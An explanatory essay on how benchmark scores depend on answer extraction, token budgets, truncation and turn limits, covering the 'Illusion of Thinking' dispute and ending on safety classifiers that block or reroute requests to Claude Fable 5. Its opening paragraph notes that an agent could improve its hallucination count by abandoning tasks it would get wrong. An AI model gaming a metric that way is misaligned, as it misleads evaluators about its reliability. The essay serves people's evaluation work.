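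Tests of agents can make abstention more explicit. In several of Artificial Analysis's tests, an agent that concludes a task is impossible can call a tool to abandon it and give a reason. In the company's legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, an abandoned task scores zero, as do empty submissions and runs that reach the turn limit, so an agent gets no credit for failing to finish. But a task with one serious hallucination also scores zero, so the headline score does not reward an agent for stopping instead of inventing something. The test's separate count of hallucinations per task leaves out abandoned and unfinished runs, so an agent could improve that figure by failing to finish the tasks on which it would have hallucinated most.

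## Whether an unreadable answer is the model's failure or the scorer's

Google's open model Gemma-4 scored 100 percent on one cybersecurity test because the score counted only the two of its 1,000 answers that the extractor could parse, and both were right. Counting the other 998 as wrong would have given 0.2 percent. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) reran the test with a standardised prompt and extraction method in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, and Gemma-4 scored 70.9 percent. Neither excluding the unreadable answers nor counting them as wrong gave a score near that, probably because the model usually had an answer that the original extractor could not parse.

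The extraction rule alone can change a score this much. In the same audit, which covered eight benchmarks and ten models, stored replies from the security model Primus-Merged scored 0.3 percent when they had to match the right answer exactly and 80.0 percent when they only had to begin with it. Gaps this large are unusual. Scores for eight of the ten models varied with the extraction rule, but the median difference was 1.3 points.

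### How an extractor finds an answer

One mathematics problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model ranking that Hugging Face used to run, asks for 11 # 5, where # is an invented operation on two numbers. The order of the numbers makes no difference, combining a number with 0 leaves it unchanged, and adding 1 to the first number raises the result by the second number plus 1. Since 0 # 5 is 5 and each of the eleven steps from 0 to 11 adds 6, the answer is 71. The table shows three invented replies, all correct, and what three simple rules would extract from each.

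| Reply | Fixed sentence | Number in a box | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Final answer is 71. I hope it is correct." | 71 | nothing | 71 |
| "The value is 71", with the 71 in a box | nothing | 71 | 71 |
| "The value is 71, which is 12 × 6 − 1." | nothing | nothing | 1 |

The leaderboard searched for the fixed sentence shown in its prompt's worked examples. Taking the last number always returns a number, but in the bottom row it is the wrong one.

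Many testers try several patterns in order, starting with the strictest. For the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after four hash signs, then in a box, then after "the answer is", and finally takes the last number that stands alone. Fewer than 0.1 percent of outputs were unreadable under this scheme. On the harder MATH problems, most failures came from a missing box.

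Software that compares formulas symbolically can also fail, either in reading a formula or in comparing it with the reference answer. The leaderboard's old software read the equation 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0 as the number 0 and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

A grader model can cope with more variation. On AIME problems, Artificial Analysis used a symbolic check first and a grader model as backup. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* reversed the order, using a grader model to extract the answer and falling back on patterns for replies the model could not handle. Testers can also skip extraction and have a model compare the whole reply with the reference answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* trained a small model to do this. On MATH, its verdicts matched those of a much larger grader 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for pattern rules.

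### Multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice answers should be the easiest to read, since each is a single letter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the prompt on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and extracted the answers with pattern rules and with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The figures are averages over the eight models.

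| Prompt | Accuracy, pattern rules | Replies the rules could not read | Accuracy, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required format | 57.8% | 5.5% | 59.7% |
| Reason step by step | 57.6% | 8.2% | 60.3% |
| Answer in a set format | 57.7% | 0.6% | 58.0% |
| Five worked examples | 60.3% | 0.8% | 60.7% |

Compared with a set format, step-by-step reasoning appears to have no effect under the pattern rules but adds 2.3 points under xFinder. On science and technology questions alone, the gain is 1.3 points under the pattern rules and 3.6 under xFinder. So the extractor affects both the models' scores and the conclusion about whether reasoning helps.

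For the step-by-step row, the two simplest scoring rules each miss xFinder's 60.3 percent by two or three points. Counting every unreadable reply as wrong gives 57.6 percent, and leaving those replies out gives 62.7. If the two extractors agreed on every reply that the pattern rules could read, the 2.7-point gap between 57.6 and 60.3 would mean that about a third of the unreadable replies were right.

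xFinder makes mistakes too. Four people read 1,000 replies and recorded the answer the model had intended. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. On the step-by-step replies, the people agreed with one another at 97.0, while the better of xFinder's two versions agreed with them at 90.3 and the pattern rules at 84.3. When the prompt set a format, all three figures were close to 98.

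### Two leaderboards that changed their rules

Before Hugging Face fixed its mathematics scores, SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* about the model's surprisingly low result. The leaderboard team answered that such models don't follow the format of the worked examples. This was true, but it left open whether a mathematics score should depend on following that format.

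Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports rescoring all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems with Math-Verify, a tool that recognises more ways of introducing an answer and more kinds of mathematical notation than the old software. The average model got credit for 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 points. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old software could not read, almost tripled theirs. On the overall leaderboard, which combined mathematics with other tests, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose 200 places or more.

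Artificial Analysis made a smaller change in April 2025, after it had tested Meta's new Llama 4 models. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the company began to accept "The best answer is A" on two multiple-choice tests. This raised Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on its Intelligence Index and Llama 4 Maverick from 49 to 50, which cut the gap between them from 13 points to 7. If the seven tests then in the index had equal weights, Scout must have gained an average of about 24 points on the two that changed. Artificial Analysis's published version history does not list the change.

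Larger models have these problems too. *BERT-as-a-Judge* covers 36 models and 15 tasks. It separately measures the points a model loses because the rules find no answer and the points it loses because they find one but wrongly reject it. A grader model supplied the reference verdicts, and people agreed with 97.5 percent of the 3,212 they checked.

| Model and kind of task | Points lost in total | No answer found | Answer found but rejected |
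|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, finding answers in a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

Llama-3 70B broke the format in more than 60 percent of its mathematics replies, and at most about half of those replies were correct. The other two models nearly always followed the format, but the comparison rejected many of their right answers, often because there was too much text after "Final answer". Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places as a result. A low rate of unreadable answers therefore doesn't prove that the scores are sound.

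### When the format is part of the task

Some tests have good reason to insist on a format. In AA-AnalystAgent, Artificial Analysis's test of data analysis, a question may ask for a percentage or a set number of decimal places, and the grader is instructed to mark the right value incorrect if it isn't in the requested form. A client who asked for an amount to the nearest cent would also expect it in that form. The grader ignores differences in thousands separators and trailing zeros, which would not bother the client.

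The strict view also makes sense when people enter whole systems in a contest. For *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) invited teams to submit programs that solve puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The best entry scored 19.8, while the organisers' own program scored 9.4 with the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The organisers credit such gains to how the teams generated and processed the model's outputs. Because this was part of the teams' work, an unreadable answer was the team's failure.

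In a test of knowledge or reasoning, however, strictness adds an error that varies by model. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) had models check claims against evidence and reply with either a code or a written label. On the FEVER dataset, a Qwen model gave an invalid code in 4 of 24,000 cases and a Llama model in 1,565. A single formatting-error rate for each model can't correct for this, because the format a model handles better can change with the dataset. Llama failed more often with labels than with codes on FEVER (8.3 against 6.5 percent), but more often with codes on the related FEVEROUS dataset (14.0 against 8.2 percent).

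The prompt may also be at fault. CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, shows the answer format with a literal placeholder. One model copied the placeholder, another continued writing the instructions, and two returned mostly empty replies. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder. None of the eight benchmarks is designed to measure whether models follow a format, so they had good grounds to replace strict extraction with a lenient grader.

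Even a test of instruction-following may need some leniency in scoring. IFBench tests whether models follow precise instructions, such as word counts. Artificial Analysis runs it in a mode that ignores asterisks and also checks each reply without its first or last line.

One solution is to ask for the answer first and the required format second. In the original version of the physics test CritPt, Artificial Analysis had the model solve the problem in its own way, then asked it to put the result into the code format the grading server needed. This uses more tokens, but the model does not have to satisfy the format while working on the physics.

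### Tool calls that the software cannot read

An agent acts by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. If the software cannot read the call, the tool does not run, and one malformed line can end the whole task.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, recorded 64 runs that ended because a model labelled L14 replied with text and no tool call. In 60 of them, the text was a tool call in a format that Ollama, the program running the model, did not recognise. L14 used that format only occasionally, and Ollama could read most of its calls.

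The researchers had decided beforehand what would end a run, and they let the scores stand, but they warn that L14's results mainly reflect how well its format suits that version of Ollama. This is fair, because anyone who uses the same model and software will have the same trouble, while a different parser might remove much of it. Repeating the runs with one would show how much.

Labels for agent failures can hide this problem. *ToolFailBench* (2026) counts a model as having skipped a tool whenever it produced no valid, executed call, so a model that tried to use the tool but made a formatting error gets the same label as one that never tried. *MANTRA* (2026), which checks whether agents follow written procedures, attributes most failures to missing calls, but notes that 21 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on cabin-safety tasks were empty records, which give little evidence of whether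 the model would have followed the procedure.

Special tool-call modes, which make a model write its calls in a fixed structure, do not prevent every error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites tests on tasks that need several calls. Models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average in these modes and 21 times with ordinary prompts.

### Learning the format or learning to reason

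Misread answers can also distort research on training. Suppose a model can solve 64 of 100 problems but writes only 49 of those answers in a form the extractor can read. Training that teaches it only the format would raise its score by 15 points, and the gain could easily be mistaken for better reasoning.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that something like this may have happened in a series of widely shared papers. The papers reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs, improved mathematical reasoning even with very few examples or with rewards unrelated to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues examined seven of the papers and found that most gave the model a score before training well below the one from its developers or from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under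 better testing.

Their first example is *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On 500 MATH problems, rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by 28.8 points, random rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewarding format alone raised it by 16.4. The paper reported a score of about 49 percent before this training, but a separate standardised evaluation reported about 64. Measured from 64, the gains would have been only about 14 points for correct answers, 6 for random rewards and 1 for format alone.

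That calculation is not quite fair, because it takes the scores before and after training from different tests. Better extraction might have raised the trained model's score as well, which would leave the original gains intact. To find out, someone would have to test both versions with the same prompt, settings and extractor. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures, so they could show that the gains were in doubt but not how large they were. Misread answers are also only one possible cause of a low baseline. Others include unsuitable sampling settings, short token limits and a lack of worked examples.

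Some of the surprising results may instead come from how well a model already suits the task. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that rewards which helped Qwen often failed with Llama and OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the field's conflicting findings to this fit. This explanation is compatible with the criticism, since a model that can already solve many of the problems has the most to gain from learning to present its answers properly.

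### Answers the model never gave

Lenient extraction can make the opposite mistake and credit answers the model never gave. SecEval, another of the audited cybersecurity tests, allowed five output tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The extractor then searched the error messages for option letters and matched enough correct answers to give a score of 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 percent. The false matches barely affected the score, but they made a run in which every request failed look like very poor performance by the model.

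Loose patterns can misread real replies too. For multiple-choice tests, Artificial Analysis looks for "Answer: X" and then tries eight looser patterns. One takes the letter after "answer is", so "the answer is arid and parched" would count as option A even if "arid and parched" were the text of another option. The loosest accepts a capital letter followed by a space. Applied literally, it would turn an abstention into a guess on MMLU-Pro, whose options run from A to J, by reading "I don't know" as option I. Such errors are probably rare, since the looser patterns apply only when the stricter ones have failed.

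A model that extracts answers can also solve the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous replies for which the only correct output was "no valid answer". With one kind of ambiguous reply to school science questions, the larger version of xFinder chose an option 67.6 percent of the time, and 82.3 percent of those choices matched the correct answer to the question. More than half of these replies would therefore have been marked correct because xFinder had answered the question itself.

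xFinder also rarely noticed when a reply conflicted with itself. It flagged 10.9 percent of 1,000 replies that argued for several options, and 1.9 percent of 1,000 whose final answer contradicted their reasoning. The second figure is less worrying, because a tester can reasonably mark the final answer and ignore the reasoning. A reply that supports several options does not commit to any of them and should not get credit for the one that happens to be right.

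Code that repairs broken outputs carries a similar risk. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) is a developer's account of a tool that scores how relevant items are to a researcher. The model's reply had hit its token limit, and the repair code assembled the surviving pieces into an object with the wrong labels. The next program could not find the scores under those labels and set them all to zero, so the user saw an ordinary report with no relevant items. The same thing soon happened in two other parts of the tool. The developer's remedy is to have the repair code return only the complete parts, and to check the labels before filling in any zeros. A benchmark that reads its grader's verdicts from structured text needs the same checks, or a truncated verdict could become a score of zero.

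### How to settle a disputed score

The quickest check is to apply a strict and a lenient parser to the same replies and publish both scores. If the models rank in the same order under both, the choice of parser matters little for the ranking. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* does this with a second parser that accepts unambiguous variants of the required answer. That parser has no access to the correct answer, so it can't search a muddled reply for the correct label, and every case stays in the denominator.

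When the two scores disagree, someone has to read the replies that the strict extractor rejected. If the extractor gives a score of *S* and rejects a share *u* of all replies, and a share *h* of the rejected replies is correct, the corrected score is *S* + *uh*. Reading a random sample of the rejected replies is usually enough. In the step-by-step test of MMLU-Redux, 8.2 percent of replies were unreadable, and a random sample of 100 of them gives the corrected score to within about 0.8 points.

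This does not catch errors in the replies that the extractor could read, so the reader should also sample some of those. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, had GPT-4o compare 100 extracted answers with the original replies. It flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. The researchers estimated that their extraction was 98 to 99 percent accurate. That is plausible, but GPT-4o could have missed errors in the 85 replies that no person reviewed.

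These checks all require the original text. Berriche and colleagues recommend that testers store every raw output and publish the rate of invalid responses, so that others can try a different extractor without rerunning the models.

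## Whether a truncated answer is a wrong answer: token budgets and reasoning modes

A lenient extractor cannot recover an answer that the model never reached. When the token budget runs out mid-reasoning, the tester knows that the model needed more tokens but not whether it would have answered correctly. Many testers count such replies as wrong, so their scores depend partly on the budget.

### How the budget enters the score

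If truncated replies count as wrong, the score at a budget of *b* tokens is

score(*b*) = P(finished by *b*) × P(right, given finished by *b*).

This is the earlier identity for overall accuracy, with coverage now depending on the budget. A larger budget never lowers coverage, but it often lowers accuracy on finished replies, because the questions that take a model longest tend to be the hardest. If the model would write the same reply whatever the budget, a larger budget never lowers overall accuracy, since it only adds finished replies.

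Suppose a model can either reason at length or answer briefly, and the short mode always finishes within 4,000 tokens.

| Mode and budget | Finished | Right when finished | Score, truncated counted as wrong | Score, truncated left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 4,000 tokens | 60% | 90% | 54 | 90 |
| Long, 16,000 tokens | 95% | 84% | 80 | 84 |
| Short, either budget | 100% | 65% | 65 | 65 |

When truncated replies count as wrong, the long mode scores 11 points below the short mode at the smaller budget and 15 points above it at the larger one. With the larger budget, the long mode finishes 35 more questions per hundred and gets about 26 of them (74 percent) right. At that rate, it matches the short mode's score once it finishes about 75 percent of the questions, so which mode scores higher depends on whether the tester's budget lets the long mode finish more than that.

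Excluding the truncated replies at 4,000 tokens would give the long mode a score of 90 and the short mode 65. The long mode could not score 90 on the full test. With 16,000 tokens it answers 80 questions correctly and leaves 5 unfinished, so it could reach at most 85. Excluding truncated replies does rank the two modes in the same order as the larger budget does. But for a product that stops every reply at 4,000 tokens, the short mode is the better choice, and the relevant score for the long mode is 54.

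*Think More or Read More?* (2026) expresses the same score as the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited tokens, multiplied by the share of that accuracy it reaches at a given cap. If the long mode's ceiling is 82 percent, the mode reaches about two-thirds of that ceiling at 4,000 tokens. This form makes it easy to fit a curve to a few measurements. However, it does not show whether the missing third comes from truncated replies or wrong ones, which a tester needs to know before deciding whether to raise the budget.

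### Experiments that change the limit

Testers sometimes copy a token cap from an older test of models that answered immediately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training models, warns that a reasoning model may hit such a cap before it reaches its answer line, and recommends checking how often this happens before trusting any score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how large the effect can be for one model on one task. Caps of 8, 16 and 64 tokens cut off every reply, and larger caps gave these results:

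| Cap | Replies that hit the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 tokens | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The first doubling of the token budget added 40 points, and the second added about one. A tester who saw only the top row might have thought the model was mediocre.

In the top row, 51.6 percent of the replies were right, although only 40.8 percent finished. The likely explanation is that at least a tenth of all the replies gave a readable answer and then kept writing until they hit the cap. A stop reason of "length" therefore doesn't prove that a reply has no answer, and a tester who marked all such replies wrong would have reported an accuracy of at most 40.8 percent.

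Something similar probably happened in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). Cutting Qwen3-4B's budget from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 62.4 to 31.9 percent. Since 93.3 percent of the runs hit the smaller cap, many of the remaining right answers must have come from truncated replies, unless the two averages weight the benchmarks very differently. Versions of the model trained to reason more briefly also used about 2,000 tokens but stayed within 1.4 points of the original score, so training the model to be brief reduced accuracy much less than cutting off its replies did.

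A fixed token limit can make a reasoning mode look harmful. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models scored lower on three of six datasets when reasoning was turned on and the token limit stayed the same. The paper attributes this mostly to replies that reached the limit without an answer. Because the researchers' computing resources dictated the limit, they based their main results on the models without reasoning. This was sensible, since the scores with reasoning would have depended heavily on the available computing power.

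*The Coupling Tax* (2026) uses much tighter limits. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B solved 87.0 percent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems under a 256-token cap, using 147 tokens on average. With reasoning and a 512-token cap, it solved about 65 percent. The reasoning mode still trailed when the researchers gave it twice the budget and reserved room for the final answer. This is a good reason to turn reasoning off in a product with such a tight cap, but it is weak evidence about which mode solves more problems. The researchers label 31.8 percent of the problems "impossible", which means only that the reasoning mode did not solve them within 512 tokens.

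For about 3 percent of the problems in the same experiment, the model found the right answer at some smaller token budget but not at 512 tokens. The researchers attribute this to the model revising right answers during longer reasoning, though chance differences between runs could also explain some of these cases.

Published scores often come from tests with different token limits. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers used to test 21 open models on AIME 2024. Seventeen models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and three had a limit of about 3,000. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit for three models, lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems with long solutions. They recommend a limit large enough to avoid cutting off answers. Their own retest also used different limits,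 with 4,096 tokens for the models built on Qwen's mathematics series and 32,768 for the others.

They also found that longer replies were wrong more often, even among replies that finished well before the limit. In the formula, this means that the second factor falls as the budget rises. The finding suggests that truncated replies would have been right less often than finished ones, as in the invented example, but it does not justify assuming that all would have been wrong.

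Raising the token limit eventually stops helping. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changed the truncation rate, because most replies that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. Counting truncated replies as wrong at 32,000 tokens therefore lowered these models' scores only slightly. Testers can find out whether a higher limit would help, with little extra compute, by doubling it on the truncated questions alone.

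A tight token budget can also hide differences in how much models write. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) tests a change to a model's memory that shortens its reasoning. If most replies reach the budget both with and without the change, both average lengths approach the budget and the saving seems to disappear. When the researchers raised the budget, the saving appeared and grew. Comparing two models' token use therefore requires the truncation rate as much as comparing their accuracy does.

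Truncated free-text replies raise a further problem because they may still have some value. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five grader models score two small models that coach dental hygiene students. Granite-4.1-8B led Qwen3-8B on 29 of the 35 combinations of grader and measure. The researchers say they only lean toward Granite, partly because some of Qwen's replies were truncated. Their procedure includes a comparison with and without the truncated replies, which is the right check when a grader's low mark for a cut-off reply can't be distinguished from a low mark for bad advice.

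### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, started the best-known argument about output limits. The researchers wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time and that models were unlikely to have memorised, so they chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

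The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them in order. One illegal move made the whole solution wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues filtered out replies that did not follow the requested format, then analysed 25 samples for each puzzle size.

Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle. Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy also collapsed as the puzzles grew. They wrote more reasoning for larger puzzles, then less near the size at which they failed, although most models were far below their token limits. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

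*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the test instead. The comment's original analysis assumed that a model had to repeat its whole list of moves at every step. On that assumption, eight disks would take about 328,000 tokens, and a 64,000-token budget would run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed.

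Commenters pointed out that the models actually wrote the list once, at the end. Lawsen's second version therefore allows ten tokens per move, so eight disks take about 2,600 tokens and even twelve fit within the budget. Its abstract claims only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching them. The second version still holds that the failures came from constraints on length, but now because the models chose to stop. The evidence is a post on Twitter that shows a model cutting its list short to avoid making the answer too long. A simulator would count that list as a failure, just like a list with an illegal move. (If the list was not in the required format, Apple's filter might have removed the reply instead.)

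Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The models did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about five times the 64,000-token budget.

The strongest objection concerns River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted every reply as a failure, so a model that correctly answered that no solution exists would have scored zero.

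According to The Decoder, Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke full of errors and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, used this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* to argue that Apple's finding still stood. But the comment's objection about River Crossing was correct.

msukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, a computational linguist's reply to both papers, calls the unsolvable cases the Apple paper's greatest weakness. It also points out that accuracy on River Crossing had already crashed at three pairs, which is solvable, and that the claim about models choosing to stop rests on a single post. The request for a program does not settle the matter either, since the models may have memorised one.

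Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version, which removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They also reported that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. A model that had stopped early to save space would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves. In River Crossing, models failed at three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves.

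These replies show that the token limit did not cause the collapse at seven to nine disks. The limit would have made success impossible only at 13 disks or more, where the complete list of moves would not fit. Removing those cases was right, because a zero there gives no information about the model.

It is less clear what the collapse reveals about reasoning. A model that has a 99 percent chance of making each move correctly, independently of the others, completes 255 moves without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time. A score near zero is thus compatible with high accuracy on each move. Shojaee and colleagues tested one possible source of such mistakes by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The collapse remained, so random word choice was not the main cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes without it.

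Lawrence Chan of METR, whose criticism The Decoder also covers, questioned the purpose of the test. Chan thinks a model shows good judgment when it writes less on a huge puzzle and offers a program instead. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether models could carry out the steps themselves, as a mathematics teacher may ask students to solve integrals by hand even though software can do them. If that is the purpose, it is fair not to accept a program, but the result does not establish a limit on what a model can do with ordinary tools.

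Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. No reply had to be long, but the model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. These results are better evidence against the token-limit explanation than either side had in June. They don't rule out accumulated mistakes, because one bad move could still spoil the attempt.

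Gemini did well on solvable versions of River Crossing. It reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, and struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Those early failures were therefore real, but they seem to reflect a weakness in those models rather than in reasoning models generally.

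Later researchers designed their tests around the dispute. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and stopped at eight disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the work into small parts and solves the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Performance in a single long reply had therefore been a poor guide to what language models could do as components of a larger system.

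### Limits in current tests

Artificial Analysis avoids most disputes over truncated answers by exempting reasoning models from its 16,384-token cap and giving them the maximum their developer allows. Counting a truncated answer as wrong is easier to justify at that maximum than at a limit the tester chose, because customers could not have obtained a longer reply in one request either. However, this rule gives models unequal budgets, so a developer who permits longer replies may gain some points. A buyer who plans to use a much smaller cap also learns little from the result.

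Tests of agents also limit the number of steps. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, which simulates several weeks of office work, an agent can take up to 500 turns on each task. The instructions state this limit and explain that only work submitted through a special tool counts. An agent that has nearly finished a report but not submitted it by turn 500 therefore gets no credit for it.

In AutomationBench-AA, agents have up to 50 turns to update customer records, calendars and other business software. The scorer checks the software's final state and awards the share of objectives met, or zero if the agent did something forbidden or the task ended in an error. If reaching the turn limit does not count as an error, an agent stopped there with four of five objectives met scores 80 percent.

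Grading the work as the agent left it makes sense when unfinished work is useful, since a company benefits from four correct records even if the fifth is missing. It makes less sense for a bank transfer that debits one account without crediting the other. A client who asked for a report by a deadline has good reason to treat a missing report as a failure. But the all-or-nothing rule is fair only if the agent is told the limit, as it is in AA-Briefcase. Otherwise, the agent can't decide when to stop improving the work and hand it in.

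### Forcing an answer

A tester who cannot raise the token budget can interrupt the reasoning and ask for a final answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested a version of this by removing the last part of models' completed reasoning and adding a sentence telling the model that it had enough information to answer. Models kept more than 90 percent of their originally correct answers with the first 75 percent of the reasoning, about 75 percent with the first half, and nearly 50 percent with the first quarter. Some answers that had been wrong became right.

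These figures roughly suggest how forcing an answer would affect the long mode's score in the invented example. At 4,000 tokens, 40 of every 100 replies are unfinished, and 26 of those would reach the right answer by 16,000 tokens. Those 26 are at least a quarter complete at 4,000 tokens. If forcing recovers half of them, the score rises from 54 to 67, slightly above the short mode's 65. The real gain might be smaller, because replies in the experiment averaged only about 2,400 tokens and these problems are harder.

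Forcing an answer also turns some non-answers into wrong answers. In the example, it would add 13 right answers and 27 wrong ones. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the long mode's net score would fall from 48 to 34, even though its accuracy would rise. Under that rule, it would be better to accept a forced answer only when the model is fairly confident in it, and count the rest as abstentions.

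How well forcing works also depends on the model and the problem. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model with its reasoning stopped at fixed lengths. Accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 stopped improving at about 256 tokens. In *Broken Chains* (2026), truncated reasoning sometimes gave worse results than no reasoning at all, though the effect varied widely between models. Truncation did less harm to reasoning written as code than to reasoning in ordinary language. A tester who forces answers should therefore include the short mode in the comparison, because turning reasoning off may work better than interrupting it.

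A forced score reflects both the model and the tester's interruption. It is a fair guide to how the model will perform in a product that interrupts replies the same way, but a poor guide if the product simply cuts them off.

### Curves, and equal cost instead of equal tokens

Testers can report the score at many budgets instead of choosing one. One run can be enough if the tester sets a high cap and records the length of each reply. The score at any smaller budget is then the share of replies that were both correct and within that budget. In the invented example, the curve for the long mode would pass through 54 at 4,000 tokens and 80 at 16,000, crossing the short mode's line somewhere between. Each budget needs its own run if the model knows its budget and adjusts to it, or if the tester forces an answer at the limit.

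A curve based on the cap doesn't show how many tokens each mode actually uses. Two modes with the same cap can use very different numbers of tokens, and a truncated reply uses the whole budget without producing an answer. At a cap of 4,000 tokens, the long mode's 40 truncated replies per hundred questions use 160,000 tokens and earn no credit.

Comparing modes at equal total token use can give a different result from comparing them at equal token caps. If the long mode averages 7,000 tokens per question and the short mode 700, the tester can generate ten short replies with the tokens needed for one long reply, then take the most common answer. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that this method, called self-consistency, and having the model review its own answer both made better use of extra computation than allowing more reasoning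 alone.

How the tester combines the short replies matters, though. Shojaee and colleagues gave the modes equal numbers of tokens and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. By that measure, the modes were about equal on MATH-500, while the reasoning modes did better on AIME 2024 and led by more on AIME 2025. Counting any right attempt suits a programmer who can run tests to find the working solution, but it overstates how useful the short mode is to someone who gets ten different answers and cannot tell which is right.

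Token prices also change, and they are rarely the same for two models. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of running its index from the token counts that providers report. Publishing the average number of tokens per question beside each score would let readers repeat the comparison at their own prices.

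## When a safety filter blocks the question or another model answers

Testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had to score questions that a safety filter had blocked and answers that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had given instead. Unlike truncated replies, these results didn't come from the model under test.

### How the filter works

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable differs in having extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies for certain topics. They trigger on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and the development of frontier AI. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the user gets a notice. In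 the API, the request ends in a refusal unless the developer has switched on a fallback.

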